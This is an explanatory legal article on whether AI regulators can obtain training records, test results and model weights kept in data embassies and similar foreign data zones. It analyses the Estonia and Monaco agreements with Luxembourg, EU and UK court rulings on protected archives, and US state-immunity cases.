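# Regulators' access to AI records and models held in data embassies and similar foreign data zones

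## Why location and immunity matter to a regulator's demand

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, in which a state keeps its data on another state's territory under an agreement that bars the host's authorities from entering, searching or seizing. After years of cyberattacks, Estonia made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017, and Monaco followed in 2021. The idea has since spread to commerce. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 under which foreign law can govern a customer's data inside a Bahraini data centre, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law with a similar aim in April 2025. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) describes both Gulf states as selling sovereignty to others rather than seeking it for themselves. "Data zones" is a convenient name for all these arrangements, governmental and commercial.

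Suppose a developer sells access to a large AI model across the European Union. It trained the model in a data zone in the Gulf, where the training records and the only full copies of the model remain. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, suspects that the model gives more help with cyberattacks than the developer has reported. It demands the records and a chance to test the model. The developer replies that the records and the model are in the zone, that local officials may not enter it, and that a foreign state's law governs the data. Whether the developer can refuse the demand on those grounds depends on rules much older than AI, some about embassies and some about how far a state's power extends.

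The case is invented, but companies do have commercial reasons to build abroad. Jesse Marks, in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (September 2026), cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. He describes American companies looking abroad for computing capacity while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates compete to supply it. Building in the Gulf does not by itself bring special legal protection, so a developer who wanted it would have to choose a site that has it.

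### What a regulator asks for

Technical documentation is the developer's written account of a model's design, the sources of its training data, the amount of computing used to train it, and what the developer knows about its limits. A regulator usually starts there, because the documentation shows what the developer believed and what it checked. Logs are records that computers write automatically while a model trains or runs. They let an official compare the written account with what happened, such as when a training run stopped and restarted or what a user typed before an accident. Test results matter most for dangerous abilities, because a developer may have found one and released the model anyway, and because raw results can look much worse than a published summary.

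Source code is the human-readable program that trains and runs the model. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model, and can alter it or remove its safeguards. A regulator that wants to put its own questions to the model needs either the weights or a connection to a machine that runs them, not just documentation.

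Storage location matters more for model weights than for reports. An employee in Dublin can email a report regardless of where the master copy is stored, and head offices tend to have copies anyway. Weights are valuable and easy to misuse, so a careful developer keeps few copies and seldom moves them. A data zone could well hold the only copies.

### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

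A state can make rules that apply far beyond the territory where it can enforce them. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, a study of how police obtain data across borders, explains that a state may legislate for conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to the matter. That connection can be harm felt on its territory or a business aiming its services at people there. The EU can therefore require a Californian developer to document a model it sells in Europe, wherever it trained the model.

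Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's authority to carry out its law by official acts, and it normally stops at the border. Shurson quotes the classic statement of this rule from the 1927 *Lotus* case, that no state may use its power "in any form" on another state's territory. *Data Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, quotes a modern version from the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts restate the international law that applies to cyberspace. This version allows two exceptions, a specific grant of authority under international law and the valid consent of the foreign government. A state with a good reason for wanting evidence still needs one of these. Shurson recounts that in the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice found that the British navy had intervened unlawfully in Albania's affairs when it tried to gather evidence on Albanian territory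 by force.

AI Office inspectors could not enter a Gulf data centre on their own authority, even if it had no special legal status. In a data embassy or similar zone, the local police may also be unable to enter on their behalf.

A production order, which is a binding demand that a person or company hand over material, is harder to classify because no official has to travel anywhere to issue one. Some lawyers argue that the state exercises enforcement power only when it punishes someone for ignoring the order. Shurson disagrees, and follows the dominant view that an order backed by a threat of sanctions is already an exercise of that power. Read strictly, that view would mean a state needs foreign consent before it orders a company to produce data from abroad.

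States have not kept to the strict reading. Yahoo! refused a Belgian prosecutor's demand, arguing that it was an American company, but Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld the demand. The court reasoned that no Belgian official had acted abroad, that the offence of not complying took place in Belgium, where Yahoo! had to deliver the information, and that Yahoo! had chosen to do business with Belgian users. A Belgian appeals court reached a similar result against Skype, which was based in Luxembourg, even though Luxembourg law prohibited disclosure to foreign states. Such a prohibition is called a blocking law, and one may also apply to a data zone.

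Shurson concludes that these orders can be lawful if the investigating state has jurisdiction over both the offence and the company, demands only digital evidence, and weighs the other state's interests and the rights of the people whose data it seeks. An order to a private company usually doesn't amount to unlawful intervention in another state's affairs, because that state can still enforce its blocking law.

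This reasoning concerns criminal investigations and only partly fits AI regulators. Their case is stronger than that of the police in one respect, because the AI Office wants a developer's own records about its own product, while the police in Shurson's examples want a customer's emails from a company that has done nothing wrong. But part of the case for reaching abroad is that storage locations are often arbitrary, and data zones are chosen deliberately. Shurson imagines an American email company with an Irish subsidiary, servers in Iceland and some copies in Britain, where Iceland would have little reason to care about a London police inquiry. The host of a data zone, however, has legislated for it or signed a treaty about it, and the customer may have chosen it for its law, so the host can point to a real interest when a foreign regulator issues an order.

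### Three routes to the material

A regulator's most direct route to the records is to order the model's developer to produce them. The regulator needs leverage over the developer, such as an office, assets, or sales that the developer does not want to lose. The developer's own staff can then fetch the records, and no official has to cross a border. But if the host or another state forbids the disclosure, the developer faces a penalty whichever order it obeys. Shurson asks how far companies should bear that burden themselves, since they choose to operate in several states and can arrange their storage with their conflicting duties in mind. A regulator could make this point especially easily against a developer that moved its records into a zone after an inquiry began.

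A regulator can also turn to the data-centre operator, often a cloud company with an office in the regulator's territory. This helps if the developer is out of reach or cannot be trusted to hand over everything. But the operator may hold only encrypted files and no key, and may not know which of a customer's files are training logs. A law that places duties on a model's developer also does not necessarily give the regulator any power over the company that rents out the machines.

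Asking the host state for help respects the territorial rule, since the host acts on its own soil. In criminal cases the usual channel is a mutual legal assistance treaty. The host state's central authority checks the request against domestic law, then a judge examines it and issues a binding order. Shurson describes the process as slow and cumbersome even for the police. These treaties exist for criminal offences, so a regulator with only administrative powers may find that none covers its request.

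This third route works less well for data zones, because the host may already have promised not to use the powers the regulator is asking it to use. In *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, identifies an enforcement gap in the commercial zones. The host does not apply its own public law to the data, and the designated state, whose law governs the data instead, may not know that a customer chose its law, may never have agreed to the role, or may have no practical way to investigate from so far away. Yeong proposes closing the gap with an enforcement agreement between the two states that covers evidence and witness statements. An AI regulator in any other country would still need its own arrangement.

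### What inviolability forbids

The strongest protection a data zone can borrow is the one embassies have under the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law text). Article 22 makes the premises of a diplomatic mission inviolable. The host state's agents may enter only with the consent of the head of the mission, and they may not search or requisition the premises or the property inside. The host must also protect the premises from intruders. Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be".

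Both rules apply even in a crisis. Eileen Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a 2009 note written for the United Nations, explains that the host may not enter the mission without consent, even in an emergency or when the mission abuses its protection. After someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman, Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and everyone in the building left the country under immunity. The host also may not seize or inspect a mission's archives or allow their use in legal proceedings, even when they are outside the mission's premises. *Diplomatic and consular law*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, treats electronic archives the same way as paper ones.

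Denza also reports that during the 1961 negotiations, several states worried about radio transmitters inside embassies, where the host could not check on them. A committee adopted wording that would have required "proper arrangements" for their use under local law. The full conference dropped those words, which might have implied a right of inspection, and kept only the requirement that the host consent to the transmitter. A host that wants to inspect equipment in a protected building therefore has to negotiate that right before it consents to the equipment.

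A data centre does not get this protection automatically. Article 1 defines mission premises as buildings used for the purposes of the mission, and Article 3 lists a mission's functions as representing the sending state, protecting its interests and nationals, negotiating, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* summarises Jovan Kurbalija's argument that a protected data vault does not represent or negotiate for anyone. Lawyers at Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, conclude that the treaties on diplomatic and consular premises are not designed for data embassies.

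The list in Article 3 is open-ended, so a state could argue that guarding its records abroad is a function of its mission. Article 24 would in any case protect the embassy's own files in a data centre. But Article 12 requires the host's express consent before a mission opens offices in another locality, and a national land register can hardly be called an embassy's archive. It is even harder to describe a private developer's model weights that way.

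States write the protection they want into a separate agreement, and its wording determines what is covered. Mando Rachovitsa's abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), describes Estonia's arrangement as a special bilateral treaty regime that gives the data centre diplomatic status. Nighat notes that no standard model exists, so each pair of states has to negotiate its own terms on jurisdiction, oversight and access.

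Even full embassy status would protect the developer in the opening case less than it might hope. Yeong stresses that an embassy is not foreign soil. The host's law still applies inside, subject to the privileges the host has granted. The host mainly gives up the power to enter and enforce that law, and keeping police out of a building does not excuse a company from answering a regulator's written demand.

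### States outside the agreement

A regulator in a third state, one that is neither the host nor the state whose data or law the zone protects, can also argue that the treaty does not bind its state. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. For duties, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create the duty and that the outside state expressly accept it in writing. An agreement between two governments to make a data centre immune therefore cannot remove a third government's power to issue orders to companies on its own territory. A host's domestic statute, which no other state has agreed to, does not bind foreign regulators either, though the host can still punish the company's local staff for obeying their orders.

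Article 34 gives regulators no right of entry, because the territorial rule keeps foreign officials out whether or not a treaty exists. It doesn't permit them to break in remotely either. Rachovitsa's paper examines the duties that third states owe a data embassy under diplomatic law, humanitarian law and the principle of sovereignty, including duties concerning cyber interference. Article 38 also allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty once the rule has become custom. The inviolability of diplomatic missions is already custom, but it is not obvious that a bilateral promise about a commercial server hall is.

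### Four questions for every case

Agreements, statutes and court rulings on data zones differ greatly in detail, but asking the same four questions about each one shows what it means for a regulator.

1. Whose authorities must stay out? A promise by the host binds the host's police, courts and inspectors. It may leave the designated state free to act, and it leaves a third state where the territorial rule had already put it, outside the door but able to give orders at home.

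2. What material does the protection cover? It might be a government's records, a mission's archives, or everything a customer stores. A copy of a test report in a Brussels office may fall outside the protection altogether, even if the original is inside it.

3. Who controls the material? The person to order is whoever can log in, decrypt the file and send it. That could be the developer, a subsidiary, the operator or a foreign government, and if it is a government the regulator may run into that state's own immunity.

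4. What can the regulator do if the answer is no? Depending on its powers it might fine the developer, treat the missing evidence as a mark against the model, or restrict the model's sale. None of these requires access to the zone, but all of them depend on the developer having something to lose in the regulator's territory.

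## Estonia's and Monaco's data embassies in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps its land register and other essential records without a paper backup, so an attack that destroyed the servers could leave the state unable to show who owns what. According to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory for innovation in government, Estonia chose to own and control servers abroad and use them both for backups and for running critical services. ERR News' *Data embassy bill passes first reading in Riigikogu* reports that supporters argued in parliament that the plan would let the state keep functioning independently of its territory in a crisis or war.

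Estonia also tried a commercial cloud. Microsoft's *Groundbreaking project assesses public cloud for a more resilient Estonia* (2015) describes a joint study of whether the State Gazette, which publishes the country's laws, and the president's website could run there. The trial used only public data, according to *The Electronic State Gazette was moved temporarily to the Cloud*, published by RIK, the agency that runs Estonia's registers. It therefore tested whether a foreign cloud could keep a public website running, which is much easier than keeping confidential registers out of a foreign court's reach. Patrick Houtsch, who directed Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews (2019) that a public cloud would not have given Estonia the same guarantees of protection, or of knowing where its data was. His centre hosted Estonia's data embassy and had a service to promote, but the legal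 point is sound, because a contract with a cloud company doesn't prevent local police from executing a warrant.

Tyson Storch, who led Microsoft's early research for the project, recalls in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that the team wondered whether data in the cloud could have the same immunity as documents in a diplomatic pouch. Estonia and Luxembourg decided that the Vienna Convention, which governs ordinary embassies, was not sufficient for hosting data. They negotiated a separate agreement and recorded this view in its preamble. The two prime ministers signed it on 20 June 2017, Luxembourg's parliament approved it by 58 votes to 2, and it took effect on 16 May 2018, according to the Estonian foreign ministry's notice *Välislepingu jõustumine* (Välisministeerium, 2018). e-Estonia (2020) reports that Estonia planned to back up ten strategic datasets in Luxembourg.

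Monaco signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it in November 2022, again by 58 votes to 2. Thierry Ewert, a lawyer at Luxembourg's foreign ministry, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia had feared a Russian cyberattack and Monaco a natural disaster, according to minutes in the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7957* (2023), a file of the ratification papers. Monaco wanted a site at least 150 kilometres away.

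### The Estonian agreement, article by article

The full text of Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia is in *Projet de loi No 7185* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), the bill that the government put to parliament. In its notes to the bill, the government explained that the data centre is not an embassy, legally or diplomatically, and that the Vienna Convention inspired many of the agreement's terms but does not apply to it. Estonia's protection therefore depends on the wording of the agreement's ten short articles.

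Article 1 of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg defines the premises as a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides for Estonian data and equipment. It defines the equipment as assets that Estonia owns, and the data as assets that the Republic of Estonia stores on that equipment in the premises. A file must meet all of these conditions to count as data under the agreement. Under Article 2, Estonia pays rent, and Luxembourg must let Estonia's authorised representative into the premises.

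Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition (taking property for public use), attachment (freezing it to secure a legal claim) and execution (seizing it to satisfy a judgment). No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. The article lists administrative officials alongside judges, soldiers and police, so it would cover a Luxembourg AI regulator.

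Luxembourg may presume Estonia's approval to enter if there is a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. An ordinary embassy has no such exception. A dangerous AI model would probably not count as an emergency, because the examples and wording suggest a physical danger that someone has to deal with on the spot. The exception also allows only entry. Article 6 protects the data itself and has no emergency exception, so a regulator could not copy the disks even after an emergency entry.

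Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the premises against intrusion and damage. Article 5 gives the equipment and software licences immunity from every form of legal process. Under Article 6, all data and information systems that Estonia stores in the premises count as its archives, and these are also exempt from search and seizure. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg must treat them like those of a diplomatic mission.

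Article 6 covers only archives kept on the premises, whereas the Vienna Convention protects a mission's archives wherever they are. The agreement therefore does not protect a second copy in a company's office in Tallinn or Brussels.

Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement, with Luxembourg law as a supplement. If the two states cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators decide it, and their decision is final. Article 9 deals with amendments.

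Either state can end the agreement under Article 10 with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot tell who that is, it must protect them as it protects its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can collect them. The drafters presumably had an occupied Estonia in mind. Even the end of the agreement would therefore not give a regulator access to the archives.

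Like an embassy, the site remains Luxembourg territory, and Luxembourg's law still applies there where it is relevant. The committee that examined the bill gave tax rules as an example, in a report in the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023). The government's notes also make clear that no individual gets immunity, so a technician working there has no personal protection from a court order.

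### How Monaco's terms differ

Luxembourg's Conseil d'État, which advises on bills, found Monaco's agreement similar to Estonia's but much more detailed. The main differences for a regulator are these:

| Point | Estonia, 2017 | Monaco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who need consent to enter | Luxembourg's | Luxembourg's and foreign ones |
| Emergency entry | Fire, or an emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety | Fire, or an emergency that requires entry to protect the premises; Luxembourg must inform Monaco at once |
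| Seizing data remotely | No express rule | Luxembourg's officials need Monaco's consent |
| Equipment | Immune from every form of legal process | Immune from execution |
| Permitted use | Compatible with the agreement's purpose and international law | In line with the agreed purpose and general principles of international law |
| Governing law | International and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg law | General principles of international law, supplemented by Luxembourg law |
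| Disputes | Negotiation, then binding arbitration | A joint commission, then binding arbitration |

The rule on remote seizure matters most for AI, because an official who wants to examine a model would usually rather connect to it than visit the building. Monaco's agreement states this rule explicitly. Estonia probably has the same protection, since copying its archives over a network is still a search of them, but a court would have to infer that from Article 6. Monaco's rule on remote seizure names only Luxembourg's officials, while its rule on entry also covers foreign ones. If a French inspector arrived with Luxembourg police, neither the inspector nor the police could enter without Monaco's consent.

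Monaco's equipment has formally weaker protection than Estonia's. Its immunity from execution prevents a court from seizing a server but does not necessarily prevent the court from hearing a case about one. The difference may be small in practice, because Article 2 of Monaco's agreement separately recognises the principality's immunity from jurisdiction.

Monaco's agents and representatives of its courts may enter the premises in Luxembourg. The Government of Monaco's *Projet de loi portant modification des articles 7 et 8 du Code de procédure pénale* (2023), a bill on criminal procedure, would also let Monaco's courts try people who hack the centre, including foreigners who act from abroad and anyone the police find in Monaco. The government explained that the centre would be the "twin" of Monaco's sovereign cloud, but the bill defines it as a data centre outside the principality's territory.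 If Luxembourg had ceded that space to Monaco, the ordinary rules on crimes committed in Monaco would have been enough.

### Who must stay out, and who can still give orders

Both agreements clearly bind Luxembourg's authorities and prevent them from entering the data embassies on another state's behalf. When the committee discussed Monaco's agreement in September 2022, a member, Laurent Mosar, asked what would happen if a third country requested access to the data. Ewert answered that Luxembourg could "en aucun cas" (in no circumstances) approve such a request. This was an official's oral answer, not a term of the treaty, but it is consistent with the text, which has no exception for mutual legal assistance. If an AI regulator in Canada or Japan asked Luxembourg for help, Luxembourg would have to refer it to Monaco or Estonia.

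Neither agreement lets a private developer rent server racks and claim immunity for them. Estonia's covers data that the Republic of Estonia stores on machines it owns. According to the minutes for 13 October 2017 in the Chambre des Députés' file, the committee was told that private companies could not have the privilege. The minutes call it the "privilège d'unité", almost certainly a slip for "immunité". Minutes cannot change a treaty, but they can help confirm its intended meaning, and these are consistent with the definitions in Article 1.

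Neither agreement excuses a company from an order from a regulator elsewhere, and a treaty between two states could not bind a third state's regulator anyway. Suppose a developer in Dublin gives Estonia a copy of its safety tests, and Estonia stores the copy in Luxembourg. If the AI Office asks the developer for the tests, the developer must still search its own files for them.

The answer is less clear if a company holds nothing itself but can reach Estonia's files, as a contractor who maintains one of the registers might with a password to the servers. If a Luxembourg court ordered the contractor to log in and download the contents, it would be searching the archives indirectly, which Articles 3 and 6 would probably forbid. Those articles don't bind courts in other countries, but Estonia would still object that the files belong to a foreign state, and the contractor might have no right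 to take them. The agreement therefore doesn't excuse a company from producing its own material, but a state's material may be protected even when a company has the technical means to get it.

A regulator's access depends more on who controls the machines than on where they are. Luxembourg's IT centre provides the room, but Estonia owns the machines and may encrypt its communications, so an order to the centre would produce little even if the agreement allowed it. The regulator would need to ask an Estonian official instead. If Estonia refuses, the regulator has few direct ways to pressure it and would have to rely on what it can demand from the developer or on restricting the developer's sales.

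### A private model on a state's servers

If Estonia licensed a language model from a company, adapted it to answer questions about its registers, and stored the weights on its own servers in Luxembourg, its copy of the model would probably count as part of its archives. Article 6 covers "all data and information systems" that Estonia stores there, regardless of who wrote the software or owns the copyright. The company that built the model has no privilege of its own.

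If the developer keeps the original model, a regulator loses little, because it can demand that model, the training records and the test results without needing Estonia's copy. But Estonia's adapted version may behave differently, and Estonia may hold the only logs of how people used it. To investigate a harmful answer from that version, the regulator would need Estonia's cooperation. Remote testing might not be technically possible, since officials told the committee in 2017 that the centre would have no internet connection. That is hard to reconcile with OECD OPSI's description of servers that can run critical services, unless Estonia planned to use some other link.

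A developer might also exploit the arrangement by deleting its own copies of a model's weights and asking a friendly government to keep the only one. This would be awkward for the developer, which needs the weights to run its product. If it kept a right to get them back, a regulator could order it to use that right. The storage could also be challenged under Article 7, because the premises are not meant for storing a company's product for the company's benefit.

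Luxembourg could not inspect the data embassy itself, so it would need evidence from elsewhere before it could complain. It would then have to negotiate and perhaps go to arbitration. The parties have two months to appoint their arbitrators. If the appointments are still incomplete after three months, either party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make them. Terminating the agreement takes two years and ends with the weights going back to Estonia. A government willing to help a developer hide a model could therefore cause a long delay, though it would put its relations with Luxembourg at risk.

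Monaco's agreement leaves slightly more room for private material. It defines "Principauté de Monaco" as the state, its services and "toutes les entités désignées par lui" (any entities the state designates). On a broad reading, Monaco could designate a developer, and whatever that developer stored would count as Monaco's. But Article 2 protects data that belongs to the principality, and the preamble's stated aim is to protect data that Monaco holds in exercising its sovereign powers. The definition therefore seems better suited to public bodies and their contractors. A model that helps run Monaco's public services could fit the preamble's aim, but a chatbot that a company sells across Europe almost certainly could not.

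### Whether EU law limits Luxembourg's promises

Luxembourg is an EU member, so it cannot agree to ignore its EU duties. The agreement conflicts with those duties only if an EU rule requires Luxembourg itself to do something the agreement forbids, such as helping inspectors enter the premises. An order from the AI Office to a developer creates no conflict because it does not require Luxembourg to do anything.

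If a conflict arose over Estonia's data, EU law would probably prevail. Estonia, like Luxembourg, is a member state, and Article 8 makes EU law part of the agreement's governing law. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to cooperate sincerely in carrying out EU law. In *Matteucci* (1988), a case about scholarships, the Court of Justice held that a bilateral agreement between two member states could not prevent EU law from being applied.

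Estonia can reasonably argue that its data embassy deserves the same protection as its ordinary embassy in Luxembourg, which is inviolable even though both countries belong to the EU. But the Vienna Convention and long-standing custom protect the ordinary embassy, and Luxembourg's government said explicitly that the Convention does not cover the data centre. In *Commission v Slovenia*, the Court of Justice dealt with the opposite situation, a national seizure of the EU's own protected archives, so the case does not settle this one.

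The Commission would probably not need to compel access in Luxembourg, because Estonia has the same duty to cooperate and can consent to the inspection or send the files. If Estonia refused when EU law required it to help, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice. Estonia probably could not avoid the Court through arbitration under the agreement, because Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids member states to settle disputes about the EU treaties outside the procedures those treaties provide.

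Monaco's case is harder because it is outside the EU and has no general duty to cooperate with the Commission. Article 10 of its agreement does not mention EU law. It applies the law in force in Luxembourg, which includes EU regulations, but only to supplement general principles of international law. Ewert's answer to Mosar does not settle the question either, because Mosar asked about third countries, and the EU is not a third country to Luxembourg.

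Luxembourg could not use its agreement with Monaco to justify breaking EU law. Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects member states' older agreements with non-EU countries, but for a founding member like Luxembourg it covers only agreements made before 1958. Monaco, however, never accepted that the Commission could override the promise it received in 2021. If an EU rule required Luxembourg to let inspectors in and Monaco refused consent, Luxembourg would face either a case at the Court of Justice for keeping them out or arbitration with Monaco for letting them in.

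## Court rulings on protected archives and state-owned companies

The rulings that best show how a court might treat records in a data zone come from other kinds of dispute, involving a police raid on a central bank, a leaked diplomatic cable, and an American subpoena to a foreign state-owned bank.

### Records in someone else's hands

In February 2015 Slovenian investigators began questioning the country's central bank about some of its staff, including the governor, whom they suspected of abusing their powers when a Slovenian bank was restructured in 2013. The central bank sent some documents, but the investigators thought it was withholding others. On 6 July 2016 they searched its premises under two court orders. They took paper files, everything in the governor's email account, and all the electronic documents from 2012 to 2014 on the governor's computers. The central bank objected that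 these included archives of the European Central Bank (ECB), which the investigators could not take without the ECB's agreement. The investigators continued without contacting the ECB.

The Commission sued Slovenia because a protocol to the EU treaties makes the Union's archives inviolable and the ECB is an EU institution. Slovenia argued that, under international law, a protected body's archives include only the documents it owns or holds. If documents remained protected when other people held them, Slovenia said, the computers of every minister who attends EU meetings would contain EU archives.

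In *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Slovenia. The Court defined the Union's archives as documents of any date, type or medium that an EU institution has produced or received in the course of its duties and that relate to its work. The documents need not be on EU premises. A separate article already protects those premises, so the article on archives would add nothing if it covered only documents held there. The Court did not regard the Slovenian central bank as a third party, and documents there qualified because the European Central Bank and the national central banks run monetary policy together and constantly exchange documents to do it.

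The court also held that the Commission did not have to show that the seizure had disrupted the ECB's work. The Commission did not have to identify a particular protected document either, because so many documents taken from a governor who helped make ECB decisions must have included some. It made no difference that the ECB had not labelled its documents, or that the protected ones might be irrelevant to the investigation.

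This reasoning would give a private developer little protection, because a company that rents servers in a data zone is not part of the host or designated state as Slovenia's central bank is part of the euro system. A public agency that runs a model for a ministry would have a better claim. Even then, the ruling would be only a loose guide, because the Court treated "archives" as a concept of EU law, separate from the concept in international law. It did not decide how far protection follows a document under a treaty like Luxembourg's with Estonia.

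Under the ruling, a host country's police could breach the protection of archives by copying a whole server that held both a developer's training logs and a foreign government's protected records, even if they wanted only the logs. The Court said that police may still seize documents that are not EU archives, and it saw no insurmountable difficulty in separating the two. Authorities can avoid the risk of copying protected records by ordering the developer to hand over its own files.

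The definition also covers documents that an institution has received. If a developer sends its test results to the AI Office, the Office's copy becomes part of the EU's archives, and a national authority cannot seize it without permission. The developer's own copy probably remains an ordinary business record, because a company under supervision is a third party.

### Asking before taking

Although the ECB's documents are inviolable, national authorities may ask it to waive the protection, and if it refuses, the EU courts can order it to give access. The ECB and the national authorities both have a duty of sincere cooperation.

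Three weeks after the raid, the ECB proposed a method for identifying its documents so that it could decide whether to waive protection, but the prosecutor called this interference in the investigation. The police copied the electronic files that winter while the ECB's representative protested, and had finished examining everything by June 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that Slovenia's conduct after the raid was a separate breach, because the authorities had not let the ECB identify its own documents and had not returned even the ones they considered irrelevant. The ECB did not propose criteria for identifying its documents until February 2018 and could not convincingly explain the delay, but the Court held that this did not excuse Slovenia.

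A regulator that wants a state's files from a data embassy should likewise ask the state first, but there is usually no court that can override a refusal. Asking also gives a dishonest holder time to delete files. The Court accepted that a request for consent might sometimes harm an investigation, but saw no need for surprise in this case, since the investigators had already asked the central bank for information several times. A regulator that feared the deletion of training logs would have a stronger argument for acting without notice, though the ruling does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

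### Copies that leave the archive

Between 1971 and 1973 the British government arranged the removal of the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. In 2010 it created a marine reserve there and banned commercial fishing. The chair of the Chagos Refugees Group challenged the decision in court, arguing that its real purpose was to stop the islanders from going home. The main evidence was a cable in which the US embassy in London appeared to describe a meeting with British officials in May 2009. WikiLeaks had passed it to the press, and two newspapers had published it.

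The British government replied that the cable belonged to the embassy's archive, which Article 24 of the Vienna Convention protects wherever it is. The trial court refused to let the claimant's lawyer treat the cable as genuine. The Court of Appeal disagreed, adopting the lawyer F. A. Mann's view that inviolability means only freedom from official interference. On this view, a court may use a document if the host state had no part in removing it.

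The dispute ended with the UK Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3)*. Lord Mance, with whom three of the other six judges agreed, rejected Mann's view and held that inviolability normally also stops the host state's courts from using a mission's documents, or copies of them, as evidence. He relied on a 1988 House of Lords ruling about the International Tin Council, whose archives had the same status as an embassy's. Under that ruling, a document could not be used in court if someone on the Council's staff had passed it on without authority and the recipient knew this. Lord Mance left open the possibility of exceptions in extraordinary cases, such as a Canadian spying trial in the 1940s that relied on papers a defector had stolen from the Soviet embassy.

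He nevertheless held that the court could use the cable, on two independent grounds. First, nothing suggested that the leaked copy had come from the embassy in London. The embassy had sent the cable to the State Department and other American authorities, marked confidential but apparently with no limit on what they could do with it. Each recipient's copy then belonged to that recipient and was no longer part of the embassy's archive. Second, publication had destroyed any confidentiality the cable had. The claimant still lost, because most of the judges thought the cable could not have changed the result.

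Two identical copies can therefore differ in legal status, depending on who holds each one and on what terms. A developer that gives a foreign embassy a copy of a safety report can still be compelled to hand over its own copy. Similarly, a test copy of a model's weights in London is not protected just because the master copy is in a data zone.

The position is less certain when the state made the original. A government might, for example, adapt a model for its own use and send the altered weights to a contractor for repair. Lord Mance gave some weight to the fact that the embassy had attached no conditions to its cable. The government would therefore have a better argument for keeping regulators away from the copy if the contract provided that it remained part of the government's archive and had to be returned after the repair. The court did not say whether that argument would succeed.

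If a whistleblower gives a regulator a file from a protected archive, the host state's courts might not let the regulator rely on it. If the file had already spread across the internet, an objection based on diplomatic law would probably fail. A regulator could also run its own tests on leaked weights, though it would have to show that they match the model on sale. Even if the weights had been widely published, the developer could still object that they are a trade secret.

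The ruling gives most data zones less protection than this may suggest. It concerns the archives of diplomatic missions, whereas the Luxembourg agreements protect archives only on the premises, and the private customers of a commercial zone have no mission. It also concerns protection in the courts of the host state. Lord Mance quoted with approval the international lawyer Rosalyn Higgins, who said that an English court could hardly protect an embassy's document from the authorities of another country where it was held. She added that an English court should still not treat the document as unprotected in its own cases merely because it was abroad.

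### State-owned companies and commercial acts

A state can also claim immunity for itself. State immunity limits the power of one country's courts over another state, and often over the companies that state owns, wherever they keep their records. A state-owned AI developer could try to claim this immunity even if it stored nothing in a data zone.

Before 1952, American courts gave foreign states complete immunity. As governments took over more businesses, other countries worried that state-owned firms would use immunity to gain an advantage over private competitors. In 1952, the US State Department adopted the restrictive theory, which keeps immunity for a state's sovereign acts but not for its private ones, which are usually commercial. Congress wrote the theory into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976.

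The Act classifies an activity by its nature, not its purpose. Conscripting soldiers is a sovereign act, but buying boots for them is commercial, because any private buyer could do the same. Selling access to a chatbot would be commercial even if a ministry owned the seller and spent the profits on hospitals. Using a model to decide visa applications would be sovereign, because no company has the power to decide them.

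US courts relied on the exception for commercial acts to decide a case that began in 2018, when a US grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes, ordered a foreign state-owned company to hand over records. Court papers called the company's owner only "Country A", but CNN (2020) identified the company as an Egyptian state-owned bank. Prosecutors under Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated foreign interference in the 2016 election, were examining whether money that passed through the bank had backed a $10 million contribution by Donald Trump to his own campaign. Prosecutors closed the investigation in 2020 without bringing charges.

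The bank argued that the 1976 Act gave it complete immunity from criminal proceedings. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this claim in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2019). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the Act's immunity applied to criminal matters, but found that one of its exceptions applied as well. This exception covers acts abroad that are connected with a state's commercial activity abroad and have a direct effect in the United States. Because the evidence was secret, the court placed the burden of proof on the prosecutors, but at this early stage they had to show only a "reasonable probability" that the exception applied.

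The judges also worried that, under the bank's argument, a state-owned business could openly break American criminal law and the government could respond only with diplomatic pressure. Other criminals would learn that they could put their records beyond a subpoena by acting through such a business. A private developer might try to do the same by keeping its records in a state-owned data centre.

In *Türkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not give immunity in criminal cases, settling a question the appeals court had avoided. A state-owned company may still claim immunity in those cases under older judge-made law. AI regulators mostly use civil powers, and the Act still governs civil cases, so a regulator's lawyers would need its commercial exception more than Mueller's prosecutors did.

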